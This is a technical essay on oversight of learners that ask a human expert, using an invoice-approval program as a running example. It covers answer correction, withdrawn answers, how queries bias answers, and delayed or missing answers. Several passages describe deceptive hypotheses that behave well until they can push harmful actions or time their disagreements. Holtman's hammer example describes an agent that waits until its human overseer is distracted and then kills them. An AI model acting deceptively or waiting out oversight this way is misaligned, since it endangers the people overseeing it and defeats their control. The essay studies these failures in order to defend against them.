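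The constants in the algorithm are also far from practical. For a target error of 1%, with a tenth of questions in dispute and a fairly simple predictor of differences, it would need more than 100 million questions answered by both people. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) describes an algorithm that needs neither a class of predictors that can capture the differences nor advance knowledge of the weak labeler's accuracy.

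The limit on missed differences is too loose to make a learner safe, because it applies to the average over all questions. A clerk's approval of the €90,000 demand may be just one missed difference in a million. The designer can add a fixed rule that large or urgent demands from unfamiliar accounts always go to the expert, whatever the predictor's output. The expert's errors would remain, because the theorem assumes the expert's answers are true.

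### Paying for an answer without following it

A person whose answers are often wrong can still be useful if the errors are predictable. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, separate the decision to buy an expert's answer from the decision to follow it. In each round, their learner has a prediction of its own, h, and a list of available experts with their fees. It can use h for free, or choose an expert and fix a correction function Δ before it sees the answer M. Its final prediction is then

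$$\hat{Y} = M + \Delta(M - h).$$

Suppose the program predicts that an order's final cost will be €5,000 and the manager says €5,600. If her estimates tend to be €200 too high, the corrected prediction is €5,400. The correction can also depend on the difference between her estimate and the program's. In the experiments, the correction is a cubic polynomial in that difference, so it can shrink large disagreements more than small ones.

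The learner has to decide whom to ask while it is still learning how to correct them. An expert's early answers may look worthless only because the correction is unfinished. If the learner then stops buying them, it never gets the data to improve the correction. The algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, deals with this as follows:

1. For each expert, fit one correction to that expert's past answers and another to the past answers of all experts. Blend the two, giving more weight to whichever has worked better for this expert.
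2. Estimate the error of the free prediction, and the error that each expert's answer would leave after the best correction. Give less weight to purchases made when the second estimate was very uncertain.
3. Score each expert by the expected reduction in error, minus the fee, plus a bonus for uncertainty.
4. Buy from the expert with the highest score if it is above zero. Otherwise use the free prediction.
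5. Observe the true outcome and update the estimates.

The bonus keeps the learner asking an expert who might still be useful. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the total error caused by unfinished corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of times the learner asks, and they make the bonus large enough to cover this error.

With high probability, the learner's regret over T rounds is of order √T log(T + 1), so the average regret per round tends to zero. Regret compares the learner with an ideal learner that knows all the probabilities and picks the best expert and the best allowed correction in every round, before seeing the answer. The theorem assumes bounded errors, a fixed model for each expert that gives the best correction in every situation, and error levels that are linear in the known features. If these models are only approximately right, the bound includes a term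 proportional to T.

The experiments used a synthetic stream and temperature records from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi. Costs include prediction error and fees:

| Stream | Response-Aware UCB | Best of seven methods that follow answers unchanged | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
| Melbourne | 4.49 | 4.61 | 2.7% |
| Jena | 3.73 | 4.02 | 7.3% |
| Delhi | 2.59 | 2.64 | 1.7% |

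When the fee in Jena rose fiftyfold, the share of rounds with a purchase fell from 96% to 0.1%. Much of the benefit seems to come from correcting the answers, because a simpler way of choosing experts did equally well on three of the four streams when it used the same corrections. The experts were simulated sensors and trained models, not humans, and their errors may be more regular than a manager's.

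The learner also sees the true outcome in every round, even when it doesn't ask an expert. This is realistic for temperatures, since the next day's temperature can be measured whether or not anyone asked for a forecast. But when the human is the only source of truth, the learner has no separate outcome to see. It learns the correction from the gap between the outcome and the expert's answer. If it records the manager's answer as the outcome, that gap is always zero and the learner finds nothing to correct. A more careful second person could supply the outcome, but the learner would then copy that person's mistakes.

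Invoices fall in between. An audit may show months later that the company didn't owe a payment, but nobody checks most other payments. Audits could still show that the manager is wrong on 60% of urgent demands, and her answer "pay" would then favor refusing by a factor of 1.5. As with any error model, the learner should apply the same correction under every hypothesis.

The theorem also assumes that asking for an answer doesn't change the answer or the outcome. It bounds only total regret, so a safe learner would still need to stop and ask when plausible hypotheses disagree about the corrected answer.

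### Withdrawing an answer

Sometimes the manager notices her own mistake later. A learner can use her correction if it has kept the contradicted hypotheses in a reserve and recorded which answers contradicted each one, but not if it has deleted them.

Suppose the invoice program uses strict elimination with such a reserve. It starts with the order rule, which is true, the size rule, the deceptive copy and ten variants of the size rule. Each variant refuses all invoices from a different supplier. As before, the manager mistakenly refuses the €3,000 invoice, and her answer now sends the order rule and the deceptive copy into the reserve. Over the next ten queries she correctly pays a small invoice, with an order on file, from each of the ten suppliers. Each answer sends one variant into the reserve, leaving only the size rule. Then she withdraws her first answer.

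The program removes that answer from every record. Nothing else contradicts the order rule or the deceptive copy, so both return. The ten variants stay in the reserve because the answers that contradicted them are still valid, even though the program asked for them based on a false assumption. The designer should recheck those answers only if the same misunderstanding could have affected them. If she had misread a rule about cancelled orders, for example, every answer that involved a cancelled order would be suspect.

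The decisions that the program made alone are a bigger problem. Say there were 100 of them between the mistake and the withdrawal, all following the size rule:

| Invoices | What the program did | Order rule | Deceptive copy | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 under €1,000, with an order | paid | pay | pay | no |
| 12 under €1,000, no order | paid | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 15 over €1,000, with an order | refused | pay | pay | yes |
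| 2 over €1,000, no order | refused | refuse | refuse | no |
| The €90,000 demand | refused | refuse | pay | yes |

The program has to review the 28 invoices on which a restored hypothesis disagrees with what it did, because it would have asked about them at the time. Two correct answers are enough to settle them. If the manager now pays one of the 15 larger invoices, the size rule drops out, and the two remaining hypotheses agree on everything except the €90,000 demand. But the 12 small payments have already left the company, so the program should start with those and try to recover the money.

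A learner that lowers weights instead of deleting hypotheses can withdraw an answer by dividing out its effect. In the earlier example with η̂ = 10%, this returns the weights of the order rule, the deceptive copy and the size rule from 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Any later answers keep their effect. If the manager replaces her refusal with "pay", the weights become 0.36, 0.54 and 0.10. An imitator, whose hypotheses predict from the whole history, should remove only the withdrawn answer's factor from the weights and keep the answer in the history, because it may have influenced what she did next.

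Yang and colleagues give a similar update for replacing the current answer with a new one. Suppose the current answer, "pay", is 80% likely to be right, and a second person, who is right 90% of the time, says "refuse". The probability that "pay" is right falls to 31%, so the system switches to "refuse", which is now 69% likely to be right. The system keeps what it has learned about the reviewers' biases.

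A human may withdraw a correct answer by mistake. Under strict elimination, this only adds queries, because removing an answer can bring hypotheses back but can't eliminate any. A replacement can eliminate the true hypothesis, so it needs the same checks as a new answer. With adjustable weights, withdrawing a correct answer also carries some risk, because it lowers the true hypothesis's odds against a rival and could push it below the threshold.

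None of this restores the guarantee for the period before the withdrawal, when the true hypothesis was missing from the plausible set for ten queries and 100 unaided decisions. To protect the guarantee during that period, the learner can act on an answer at once but update the weights only after a second person or an audit confirms it. Rival hypotheses then stay plausible for longer, which means more queries. If a rival leads to disagreement on one invoice a day and confirmation takes 30 days, the manager answers about 30 queries to remove it instead of one. A learner with adjustable weights can avoid some of these extra queries by waiting for confirmation only when an answer would remove a hypothesis from the plausible set.

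## Keeping the query from changing the answer

A second person or an audit can confirm the office manager's answer, but neither shows whether she would have decided the same way if the program hadn't asked. An imitator's strongest guarantees depend on whether asking changed her decision, because they compare the imitator with the human it replaces.

### The fairness condition

In their proofs, Cohen and colleagues record whether the learner or the human chose each action. Under their Definition 11, the environment is fair if what happens next doesn't depend on this record, and the human is fair if her choice doesn't depend on who chose the earlier actions. Both may still react to the actions themselves. For example, a supplier may send more invoices because the company pays quickly, but not because the program made the payments. Without this condition, a learner could copy the human's actions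 exactly and still cause different events.

Real environments can violate the condition. Kosoy notes in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference. For example, if the program pays within a second and the manager takes an hour, a fraudster can tell which is handling the account.

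Theorems 4 and 5 start from an inequality about a single step. While the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, the imitator takes an action a on its own with at most the human's probability, π_d(a). It also asks with probability θ, and the human then chooses a with probability π_d(a). Adding the two gives

$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a) \;\le\; (1+\theta)\,\pi_d(a).$$

A deceptive hypothesis can push the imitator up to this limit. Suppose the manager pays half of a certain kind of invoice, and a plausible rival hypothesis predicts that she pays 70%. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for paying and 0.3 for refusing, which sum to 0.8, so the program asks with the remaining probability of 0.2. It pays with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is 1.2 times her own rate. Cohen mentions in the comments that a deceptive hypothesis could still try to shift probability between actions the human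 might take anyway, but each answer counts against it.

The proof multiplies these factors over all the steps to compare whole courses of events. If the query probabilities add up to 3, no particular course of events is more than e³ (about 20) times as likely with the imitator in charge as with the human in charge. The multiplication needs fairness because the human chose every earlier action in one case and the program chose most of them in the other. Her probabilities at each step match between the two cases only if that difference doesn't affect her or the environment.

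By Theorem 4, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two courses of events grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average per step falls towards zero. The imitator can cause only events that the human could also cause, but the human might cause others.

Theorem 5 shows that events the human would almost never cause are also unlikely with the imitator, but its bound is very weak in practice. With two actions, w = 0.2, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 only for events that the human would cause with probability below about 10^(−278,600). It is this weak because Theorem 1 limits querying only on average, and a rare disaster might happen in just those runs where the program asks far more than usual. The guarantee is much better for an event that the human would never cause, because the event's probability stays at zero as long as the truth is in the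 plausible set.

### Learning the human as she answers queries

The learner's only evidence is the answers to its queries. If asking changes the answer, the learner builds an accurate model of how the manager answers queries, which may differ from how she does her job.

Suppose that asking makes some harmful action up to c times likelier. Write u(a) for its probability when she works undisturbed, so that its probability in answer to a query is at most c × u(a). The true hypothesis now describes the answers to queries. The imitator therefore takes the action alone with probability at most c × u(a), and through a query with probability at most θ × c × u(a). In total,

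$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a) \;\le\; c\,(1+\theta)\,u(a).$$

The factor 1 + θ shrinks to 1 as the program stops asking, but c remains. The program keeps copying the distorted answers on every invoice it handles alone.

For example, the manager pays 2% of urgent demands that have no order when she works through her own pile. She pays 10% of those the program asks her about, because she assumes it found something in their favour, so c is 5. If the program still asks 30% of the time, it pays at most 5 × 1.3 × 2% = 13% of these demands. Once it has learned her answers, it pays 10% of them without asking.

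| Event | Manager undisturbed | Program after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a given demand | 2% | 10% |
| Pays at least one of ten | 18% | 65% |
| Pays three in a row | 0.0008% | 0.1% |

The three-in-a-row case is 125 times more likely, because the factor of 5 applies to each demand. The divergence also stops falling towards zero and stays at about 0.084 nats per demand.

A human can be fair even if being asked changes her answer. In the proofs, she acts only when the learner asks, and the comparison is with a world where it asks her at every step. If her answer depends on the present question but not on the record of earlier ones, she is fair and both theorems hold. They then guarantee that the imitator behaves like a manager who answers queries all day, which is the wrong baseline for a designer who wanted her undisturbed judgment.

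A learner that seeks the right answer is less vulnerable to queries that change the human's answer, because its guarantee uses η, the human's error rate when queried, which already includes any effect of asking. The designer only has to measure that rate, not how often the human errs in her ordinary work.

Asking can also make her more careful. If she paid only 0.5% of the demands the program asked about, c would be 0.25, and the program would learn to do better than she does at her desk.

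### Five routes of influence

A query can affect the answer in several ways, and fairness covers only some of them.

| Route | Example | Does fairness exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the program is asking | She answers as she would like the program to behave | No |
| Wording and order | Refusing requires a written reason, paying doesn't | No, if they don't depend on who chose earlier actions |
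| Seeing predictions | The query says that she will probably pay | Usually, because the predictions depend on which earlier actions were hers |
| The learner's earlier actions | She trusts a supplier because the company has paid it before | Only if her reaction depends on who made the payments |
| Selection of questions | A deceptive hypothesis disagrees when she is busy | No, since fairness doesn't restrict the hypotheses |

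*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) provides direct evidence for the first route. In five studies, people played the ultimatum game, in which a player accepts or rejects a proposed split of some money. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the payouts were between $1 and $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who believed that their decisions would train an AI held out for a fair share more often, even when it cost them money. An imitator trained on these decisions would learn how people play when they are setting an example, which may be better behaviour but differs from how they play otherwise.

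The last route builds on the others. A deceptive hypothesis can trigger a query at any time by disagreeing with the truth. Choosing the moment would gain it little if the manager's answers didn't vary with time or conditions. But if she approves almost anything late on a Friday, the hypothesis can wait until then to disagree. This problem is separate from the difficulty of the question, since the same invoice might get the right answer on Monday. Kosoy says that her assumption about the safety of asking "can and should be questioned".

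### What happens when people see the predictions

A designer may want to save the manager time by showing her what the program expects. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of showing people suggested answers in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, five workers labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the answer form.

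| Share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 people | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highlighted labels produced the 38%. People who saw suggestions were no faster, but they reported more confidence in their answers. One theme, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 occurrences to 19. GPT-4 also seemed to perform much better when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against answers it had influenced. Its average on a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

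A learner that showed its predictions would get the same flattering result. Its hypotheses would gain weight from answers they had helped to produce. Taking a vote wouldn't help, because the suggestions also increased agreement among the five people. The task was subjective, so the experiment can't show how many of the changed labels were wrong. Experts might also resist suggestions better than crowd workers.

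In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The task had right answers, and the experimenters had planted the errors. People caught 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules of the task.

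If the manager were misled that easily when the program showed her a deceptive hypothesis's prediction, she would confirm it 69% of the time. At that rate, assuming any error rate below one half would not protect the true hypothesis. But the experiment had no group without suggestions, so some of these errors may reflect the difficulty of the tables.

Half the participants in the experiment had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggested figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they accepted more wrong ones but also wrongly rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

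Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, which had no measurable effect on how people responded to the next seven. This is mildly reassuring, since a deceptive hypothesis starts with a run of good predictions, but three correct suggestions are a poor test of the trust people could develop in a program over a year. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

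They also cite a 2010 finding by Fort and Sagot that people who correct ready-made labels make more systematic errors and fewer random ones than people who label from scratch. This is a bad trade-off for a learner even if the total number of errors falls, because asking again and taking a vote tend to leave systematic errors in place.

### Feedback that improves the answers

Influence from the learner can also be useful. In Cha's *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction*, 127 doctors, none of them radiology specialists, labelled chest X-rays for a small neural network. Sixty-two of them separated normal images from abnormal ones, and the other 65 separated edema from pneumonia. In each of four rounds, the doctors studied seven images from the network's training data for 12 seconds each, then labelled 30 new ones, and the network trained on their answers. In the control condition,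 which made up half the design, the doctors saw the seven images without labels.

The groups did not differ significantly at the start. By the fourth round, doctors who had seen the labels were more accurate than the controls by 0.77 standard deviations in the first task and 1.01 in the second. The networks they taught were also better, by 0.55 and 1.02.

Unlike the suggestions in the other two experiments, the feedback showed the doctors correct labels for past images and never the network's prediction for the current one. The network also picked its questions at random, so no hypothesis could influence the choice. A designer could copy this feedback by showing the manager audited invoices from previous months, including some she got wrong. This might lower her error rate without hinting at the current answer.

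Her answers would also change over time, so an imitator would need a hypothesis that describes her improvement. Cha assumes that the feedback is true. If the examples were the program's own unaudited decisions, the manager could learn the program's mistakes and later confirm them.

### Holtman's hammer

A learner can influence the human through its actions even if it never shows them a prediction. Koen Holtman, who works on AI safety, gave an extreme example in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. A human works alone with an agent and keeps a hammer to smash it if it misbehaves. The agent has ten billion candidate policies with equal prior weights, one of which is the human's own. Each of the others pursues a different goal and takes the hammer into account, so it does exactly what the human expects until the human is distracted enough for the agent to kill them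 with a single action. At that moment, all the wrong policies choose to kill the human because doing so serves each of their goals, even though they would disagree about what to do next.

With α = 10⁻⁴, the plausible set can hold 10,000 policies. All ten billion have predicted equally well, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which ones are included, and the human's policy has about a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. The agent finds no disagreement within the set, so it kills the human without asking. Afterwards its policies disagree, so it asks for help, but the human is dead and does nothing. The agent then drops every policy that predicted anything else and ends up doing nothing too.

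The imitator has now converged to its demonstrator by the theorems' standard. Holtman draws the absurd conclusion that the right policy was always that of a human who intended to get killed. He calls this a "self-fulfilling trajectory".

Cohen replied that with a small enough α, the true policy is as likely as desired to stay in the plausible set forever. The agent may go a long time without asking, but as soon as the other policies would harm the human, the true policy differs from them and the agent asks. Holtman worked through the case of α = 10⁻¹¹, found that all ten billion policies stay in the set, and agreed that the killing no longer happens. The guarantee in Theorem 2 also requires a smaller α. The true policy's prior weight is 10⁻¹⁰, so α = 10⁻⁴ is a million times too large.

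This answers the example, but Holtman's underlying point holds at any α. The human's policy is a fixed rule for reacting to every possible history, and the agent's behaviour affects which history occurs. Suppose the program handles all routine invoices for two years, and the manager forgets how to recognize a forged order. Her policy always included what she would do after two years without practice, so the true hypothesis can predict her careless approvals perfectly and stay in the plausible set throughout. The program will then copy those approvals.

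Fairness excludes this case because her skill depends on who handled the earlier invoices, so Theorem 5 gives no protection, even with a smaller α. The designer has to keep her in practice, for instance by giving her a share of the routine invoices. Holtman suggests causal models as a better mathematical tool for situations where the agent and the human's policy affect each other.

### Hiding predictions and balancing the question

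The simplest protection is to hide the program's predictions until the manager has answered. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels short texts in several languages with attributes of the speaker, shows annotators a model's output only after their first judgment. Even at that stage, the output helped identify cases that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian.

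The invoice program could work the same way. It would update its weights on her first answer, then show her any conflicting prediction before making a payment. If she changes her mind, her second answer can decide what happens to the invoice. The program shouldn't use that answer in place of the first to update its weights unless the designer has measured her error rate on answers given after seeing a prediction.

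Even when the program hides its prediction, she can learn something from being asked. The program asks only when its hypotheses disagree, so she knows that the invoice is unusual and may guess which answer the program doubts.

Both answers to the question should also take equal effort. If refusing an invoice requires a written reason and paying it takes one click, the results of Beck and colleagues suggest that she will refuse too few. A designer who can't make the effort equal should make the more dangerous answer take more work.

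### Random order

An answer can also depend on the questions that came before it. Shuffling the questions keeps this from consistently favouring one kind of invoice. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked the passages they found annoying in research papers, with the passages in random order and some repeated without notice. One annotator marked 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Because the order was random, such a drift affects all groups of passages about equally, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the rates themselves.

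A program that imitates the manager needs to learn how often she pays, and shuffling won't correct that rate if her willingness to pay drifts from 5.6% to 10% for every kind of invoice. The program also can't shuffle freely, because invoices arrive one at a time and each answer determines what it needs to ask next. It can collect the queries that aren't urgent and shuffle each day's batch, but it has to send her an urgent demand immediately, so she can tell that it's urgent.

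### Decoy queries

A decoy is a query about an invoice on which all plausible hypotheses agree. Decoys make it harder for the manager to infer anything from being asked. Suppose she should refuse half of the program's 40 real queries but only 2% of invoices overall. If she notices this, she may start refusing without reading. Adding 160 randomly chosen decoys lowers the share she should refuse from 50% to about 12%, but gives her five times as many questions to answer.

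Decoys can also reveal that the learner has lost the true hypothesis without noticing, a failure unrelated to influence. In the earlier example where the program kept only the size rule, a decoy about a €400 invoice without an order would have brought the answer "refuse". That answer contradicts the only remaining hypothesis, which shows that something has gone wrong. In a learner with adjustable weights, the same answer could raise the true hypothesis's weight back above the threshold. Decoys don't weaken the guarantee that the true hypothesis stays plausible, as long as her error rate on them is also at most η̂.

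Checking that she still gets easy decoy questions right doesn't show whether the program is influencing her. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, each person's task included two check questions, chosen because nearly everyone had agreed on them in an earlier trial. People failed 11.6% of these checks overall, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. Yet the overlap with GPT-4's labels on the ordinary questions had doubled. Suggestions can most easily change an answer when people are unsure, and the check questions left out those cases.

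### Comparing answers with undisturbed decisions

To measure c directly, the designer needs to know what the manager would have done if the program hadn't asked. The program can send a random half of the invoices it would have asked about to her ordinary pile, unmarked, and ask about the other half as usual. Because the split is random, both halves are equally difficult, and any systematic difference in her decisions comes from the asking.

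Common harmful actions are fairly easy to check this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level, the designer needs about 140 invoices in each half. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 in each. No realistic trial could show that c is close to 1 for the very rare disasters that Theorem 5 is about.

If the ordinary pile works well, the program could send all its queries there and learn only from decisions that the query hasn't influenced. This suits invoices that can wait until she reaches them.

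Answering queries may influence even these decisions. WashU reports that participants in the ultimatum game kept behaving differently after learning that their decisions no longer trained an AI. If the manager applies her habits from answering queries to her own pile, both halves of the trial will shift together, and the measured c will be too close to 1. The designer should therefore record a sample of her decisions before she hears about the program. That sample becomes less useful as suppliers and frauds change, and nobody can collect a new one from the same manager once she knows about the program.

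## Deciding what the learner does while an answer is late or missing

Sending a question to the office manager's ordinary pile keeps her answer natural but delays it. The proofs ignore this delay because in them the answer always arrives before anything else happens. Kosoy's algorithm, from the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, depends on the explicit assumption that asking can't turn a safe course into an unsafe one. Kosoy let the assumption stand "for now", which fits her method of solving a simplified problem first and relaxing the assumptions later, as she describes in a discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*.

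### When asking is the unsafe choice

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, when an obstacle appears 90 metres ahead. Braking or changing lanes would avoid it. The car has two plausible hypotheses about what its human driver would do, one that she would brake and the other that she would change lanes, so it asks her. She needs five seconds to look up and understand the question, but the car reaches the obstacle in three. It would have avoided the obstacle if it had acted on either hypothesis instead of waiting for her answer.

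This also weakens the protection against deception. Demski argued that a deceptive hypothesis can only agree with the good one or block the output. In the car example, blocking the output for three seconds is enough to cause the crash, and a deceptive hypothesis can do that by disagreeing at the right moment.

Slower decisions have the same problem in a milder form. The company loses nothing by holding the €90,000 demand for a week if it is a fraud, but if it holds a genuine electricity bill for long enough, its power will be cut off.

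In the same comments, Christiano also worried that all the aligned systems might block at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies run copies of the invoice program, and one service answers their queries at a rate of 30 an hour. If each copy has one invoice to process and independently has a 1% chance of asking about it, the service gets about ten queries and clears them in 20 minutes. Then a new tax rule changes the layout of every invoice, and all 1,000 copies ask at once. About 30 companies get an answer in the first hour, and the last one waits about 33 hours.

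Kosoy replied that people needn't begin by overseeing "trillions of robots" in this way. They could start with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world, and leave that problem to it. This makes sense for a research project, which can usually wait for an answer, but it doesn't help a designer whose program already runs in many places with the same hypotheses.

### How delay multiplies queries

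Suppose one invoice arrives at each step, and d more arrive before the manager answers a query. The manager never errs. The program uses strict elimination and keeps asking about disputed invoices while it waits.

Divide the run into blocks. Each block opens with a query and covers that step and the next d, so it contains at most d + 1 queries. The next block opens with the first query after that. By then the answer to the earlier opening query has arrived and removed every hypothesis it contradicts. The new opening query is a dispute among the survivors, so its answer contradicts at least one hypothesis that was still on the list. Each block therefore accounts for a different false hypothesis, and there are only N − 1 of those. The total is at most

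$$(N-1)(d+1).$$

With 100 hypotheses and a delay of 20 steps, this is 99 × 21 = 2,079 queries, compared with 99 if answers are immediate. This worst case occurs in the example of the 100 suppliers, where each hypothesis names a different one as the fraud, if each of the 99 honest suppliers sends 21 invoices in a row. The first answer about each supplier shows whether that supplier is the fraud, and the other 20 add no information.

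Delay doesn't make the program's unaided decisions less safe. False hypotheses stay on the list for longer, so the program acts alone less often and asks more. But each extra query is another chance for the manager to be wrong. If she were wrong on 1% of queries, she would give about 21 wrong answers in the worst case instead of one, and a single wrong answer is enough for strict elimination to discard the true hypothesis.

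If invoices can wait, the program can avoid the extra questions by asking one at a time, holding all other disputed invoices until the manager answers, and then rechecking them. The manager then answers at most 99 questions, although as many as 2,079 invoices may have to wait.

With adjustable weights, a delay of 20 steps multiplies the number of queries by less than 4, rather than by 21. Ruling out one deceptive hypothesis took about 7.5 queries without a delay, at an error rate of 10%. The delay adds at most 20 more, for a total of up to about 27.5, because the program keeps asking while the answers it needs are on their way.

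Assuming a fixed delay is optimistic. If the program asks 40 questions a day and the manager can answer 30, then after 30 days she has 300 unanswered questions, which would take her ten days to answer. The longer delay lets more disputes pile up, which makes the delay even longer.

In Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Christiano considers a system that answers 100,000 questions a day when a human has time to check only one. The system acts without waiting for the check, and a day counts as bad if any answer is unacceptable. Under his assumptions about the predictor, checking a random question each day could allow a million bad days. If the system keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and at least a thousandth of them are good enough, checking the most disputed question limits the number to 1,000. So a manager with a backlog should probably start with the most disputed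 questions, though 1,000 bad days is far too many if any of them could be catastrophic.

### Results on delayed feedback

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay multiplies the regret bound when an adversary chooses the outcomes, but only adds to it when the outcomes are random.

Their method for the adversarial case, BOLD, runs several copies of a learner that was designed for immediate feedback. After a copy makes a prediction, it is busy until the feedback on that prediction arrives. Each new question goes to a free copy, or to a new one if all are busy, so no copy ever experiences a delay. If at most G answers are outstanding at any time, G + 1 copies are enough. If one copy has a regret of at most f(n) over n rounds, the total is at most

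$$(G+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right).$$

If each query counts as a loss of 1, then f(n) for enumeration is the smaller of n and N − 1, and over a long run the formula gives (N − 1)(d + 1), the same limit as before. For a learner whose regret grows as √n, a delay of 20 multiplies the bound by √21, or about 4.6.

BOLD extends an algorithm that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002 for a fixed delay of d rounds. They proved that no method can beat their algorithm in the worst case if the learner eventually sees the full outcome. An adversary can repeat each outcome for d + 1 rounds and then change it, so the feedback always comes too late to use.

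When outcomes are random, delay adds regret roughly equal to the largest number of answers outstanding at once. This number can stay moderate even if some delays are very long. Joulani and colleagues bound its expected value at about 67 when delays average 20 steps over 10,000 rounds. They treat each delay as an independent draw from one distribution, which is wrong for a manager who puts off hard questions or goes on holiday. Mesterharm's earlier results, which they summarize, instead use the gaps during which no feedback arrives. These results suit someone who answers all her waiting queries every morning. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites newer work on excessive delays and on learning with limited capacity.

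Ordinary invoices may resemble the random case, but a deceptive hypothesis could lead to disputes over 21 invoices in a row, so a designer worried about deception should plan for multiplication.

### When the human doesn't answer

If the manager skips questions at random, the missing answers only slow the program down. But if she skips the hard ones, her silence is evidence, and a program that ignores it can end up favouring the wrong hypothesis.

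Suppose she responds to urgent demands from unfamiliar accounts as follows:

| Her response | When "refuse" is right | When "pay" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 5% | 5% |
| Pays | 10% | 80% |
| Doesn't answer | 85% | 15% |

She answers only 15% of the demands that she should refuse, and two thirds of those answers are wrong, so she wrongly pays 10% of the demands. If a designer sets the assumed error rate, η̂, to that 10%, each answer multiplies a rival's odds against the truth by 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 1/9, or about 6, on average. The guarantee that the truth stays plausible requires this average to be at most 1.

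Of 20 demands that she should refuse, she typically pays two, refuses one and leaves 17 unanswered. A program that ignores silence and assumes a 10% error rate gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of paying. A program that uses the table counts each silence as a factor of 85/15, or 5.7, in favour of refusing, and each payment as a factor of 8 in favour of paying. It gives odds of about 100 billion to 1 in favour of refusing.

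Those odds are accurate only if the table is. If the manager is on holiday, she leaves every demand unanswered, genuine or not, and the program would assign near certainty to a conclusion it has no evidence for. An "I don't know" button helps because it distinguishes a manager who can't answer from one who is away. Even then, the designer has to measure how often she presses it for each possible right answer.

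A simpler approach is to ignore silence and measure the error rate only on the questions she answers. Here that rate is 67%, which exceeds any assumed rate below one half, so these demands should go to someone else.

### Waiting for an epiphany

A person who can't answer a kind of question today may be able to later, and Huang and colleagues model this mathematically. The human can answer some questions from the start. The rest fall into K kinds, and she says "I don't know" to all of them at first. Each new query of a given kind has a probability β of producing an epiphany, and from then on she can answer every question of that kind. The learner doesn't know K or which questions belong to the same kind.

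The EPICAL algorithm handles the case where one hypothesis is exactly right. It works like enumeration on randomly drawn questions, except that it changes nothing when the human says "I don't know". It stops when the remaining hypotheses disagree on at most a fraction ε of all questions, and returns any one of them.

With one unknown kind and an allowed failure probability δ, waiting for the epiphany takes at most (3/β) ln(4/δ) queries. The full bound also includes the queries needed to learn from only the questions the human already understands, and the usual number needed to learn with a human who can always answer. If β is 5%, the epiphany takes about 20 queries on average. At δ = 1%, the bound on the wait is about 360 queries.

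A second algorithm, Oracular-EPICAL, allows for the case where no hypothesis is exactly right. It keeps every hypothesis whose error rate on the data so far is close enough to the best one's, and it widens this margin as the share of unanswered questions grows. The wider margin keeps the best hypothesis from being discarded just because answers that would have favoured it are missing. For K kinds, the algorithm needs roughly K/β extra queries, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how widely the hypotheses disagree. The margin includes about 14 times the share of unanswered questions, so if that share exceeds about 7%, the algorithm can't discard any hypothesis.

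In simulations, the number of extra queries depended on where the gap in the human's knowledge lay. Huang and colleagues had EPICAL look for a cut-off at 0.5 on a line from 0 to 1. When the human couldn't answer between 0.4 and 0.6, the number of extra queries rose almost in proportion to 1/β. When the gap was between 0.7 and 0.9, β hardly mattered, because the learner soon had no reason to ask there. An approximate version of Oracular-EPICAL, which learned to recognize the handwritten digit 5, behaved similarly. If the human was unsure about 3s, which look like 5s, a small β made the learner need as many labels as one that didn't choose its questions, while being unsure about 1s had little effect.

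A safe learner can't stop where EPICAL stops, because the €90,000 demand could be among the small fraction of questions still in dispute. But it can use the rule of changing nothing after "I don't know". Enumeration with this rule never eliminates the true hypothesis as long as the answers she gives are right. It needs at most N − 1 answered queries, plus the unanswered ones. With three unknown kinds and β at 5%, the unanswered ones add about 60 queries on average. If each kind comes up once a month, the epiphanies take about 20 months.

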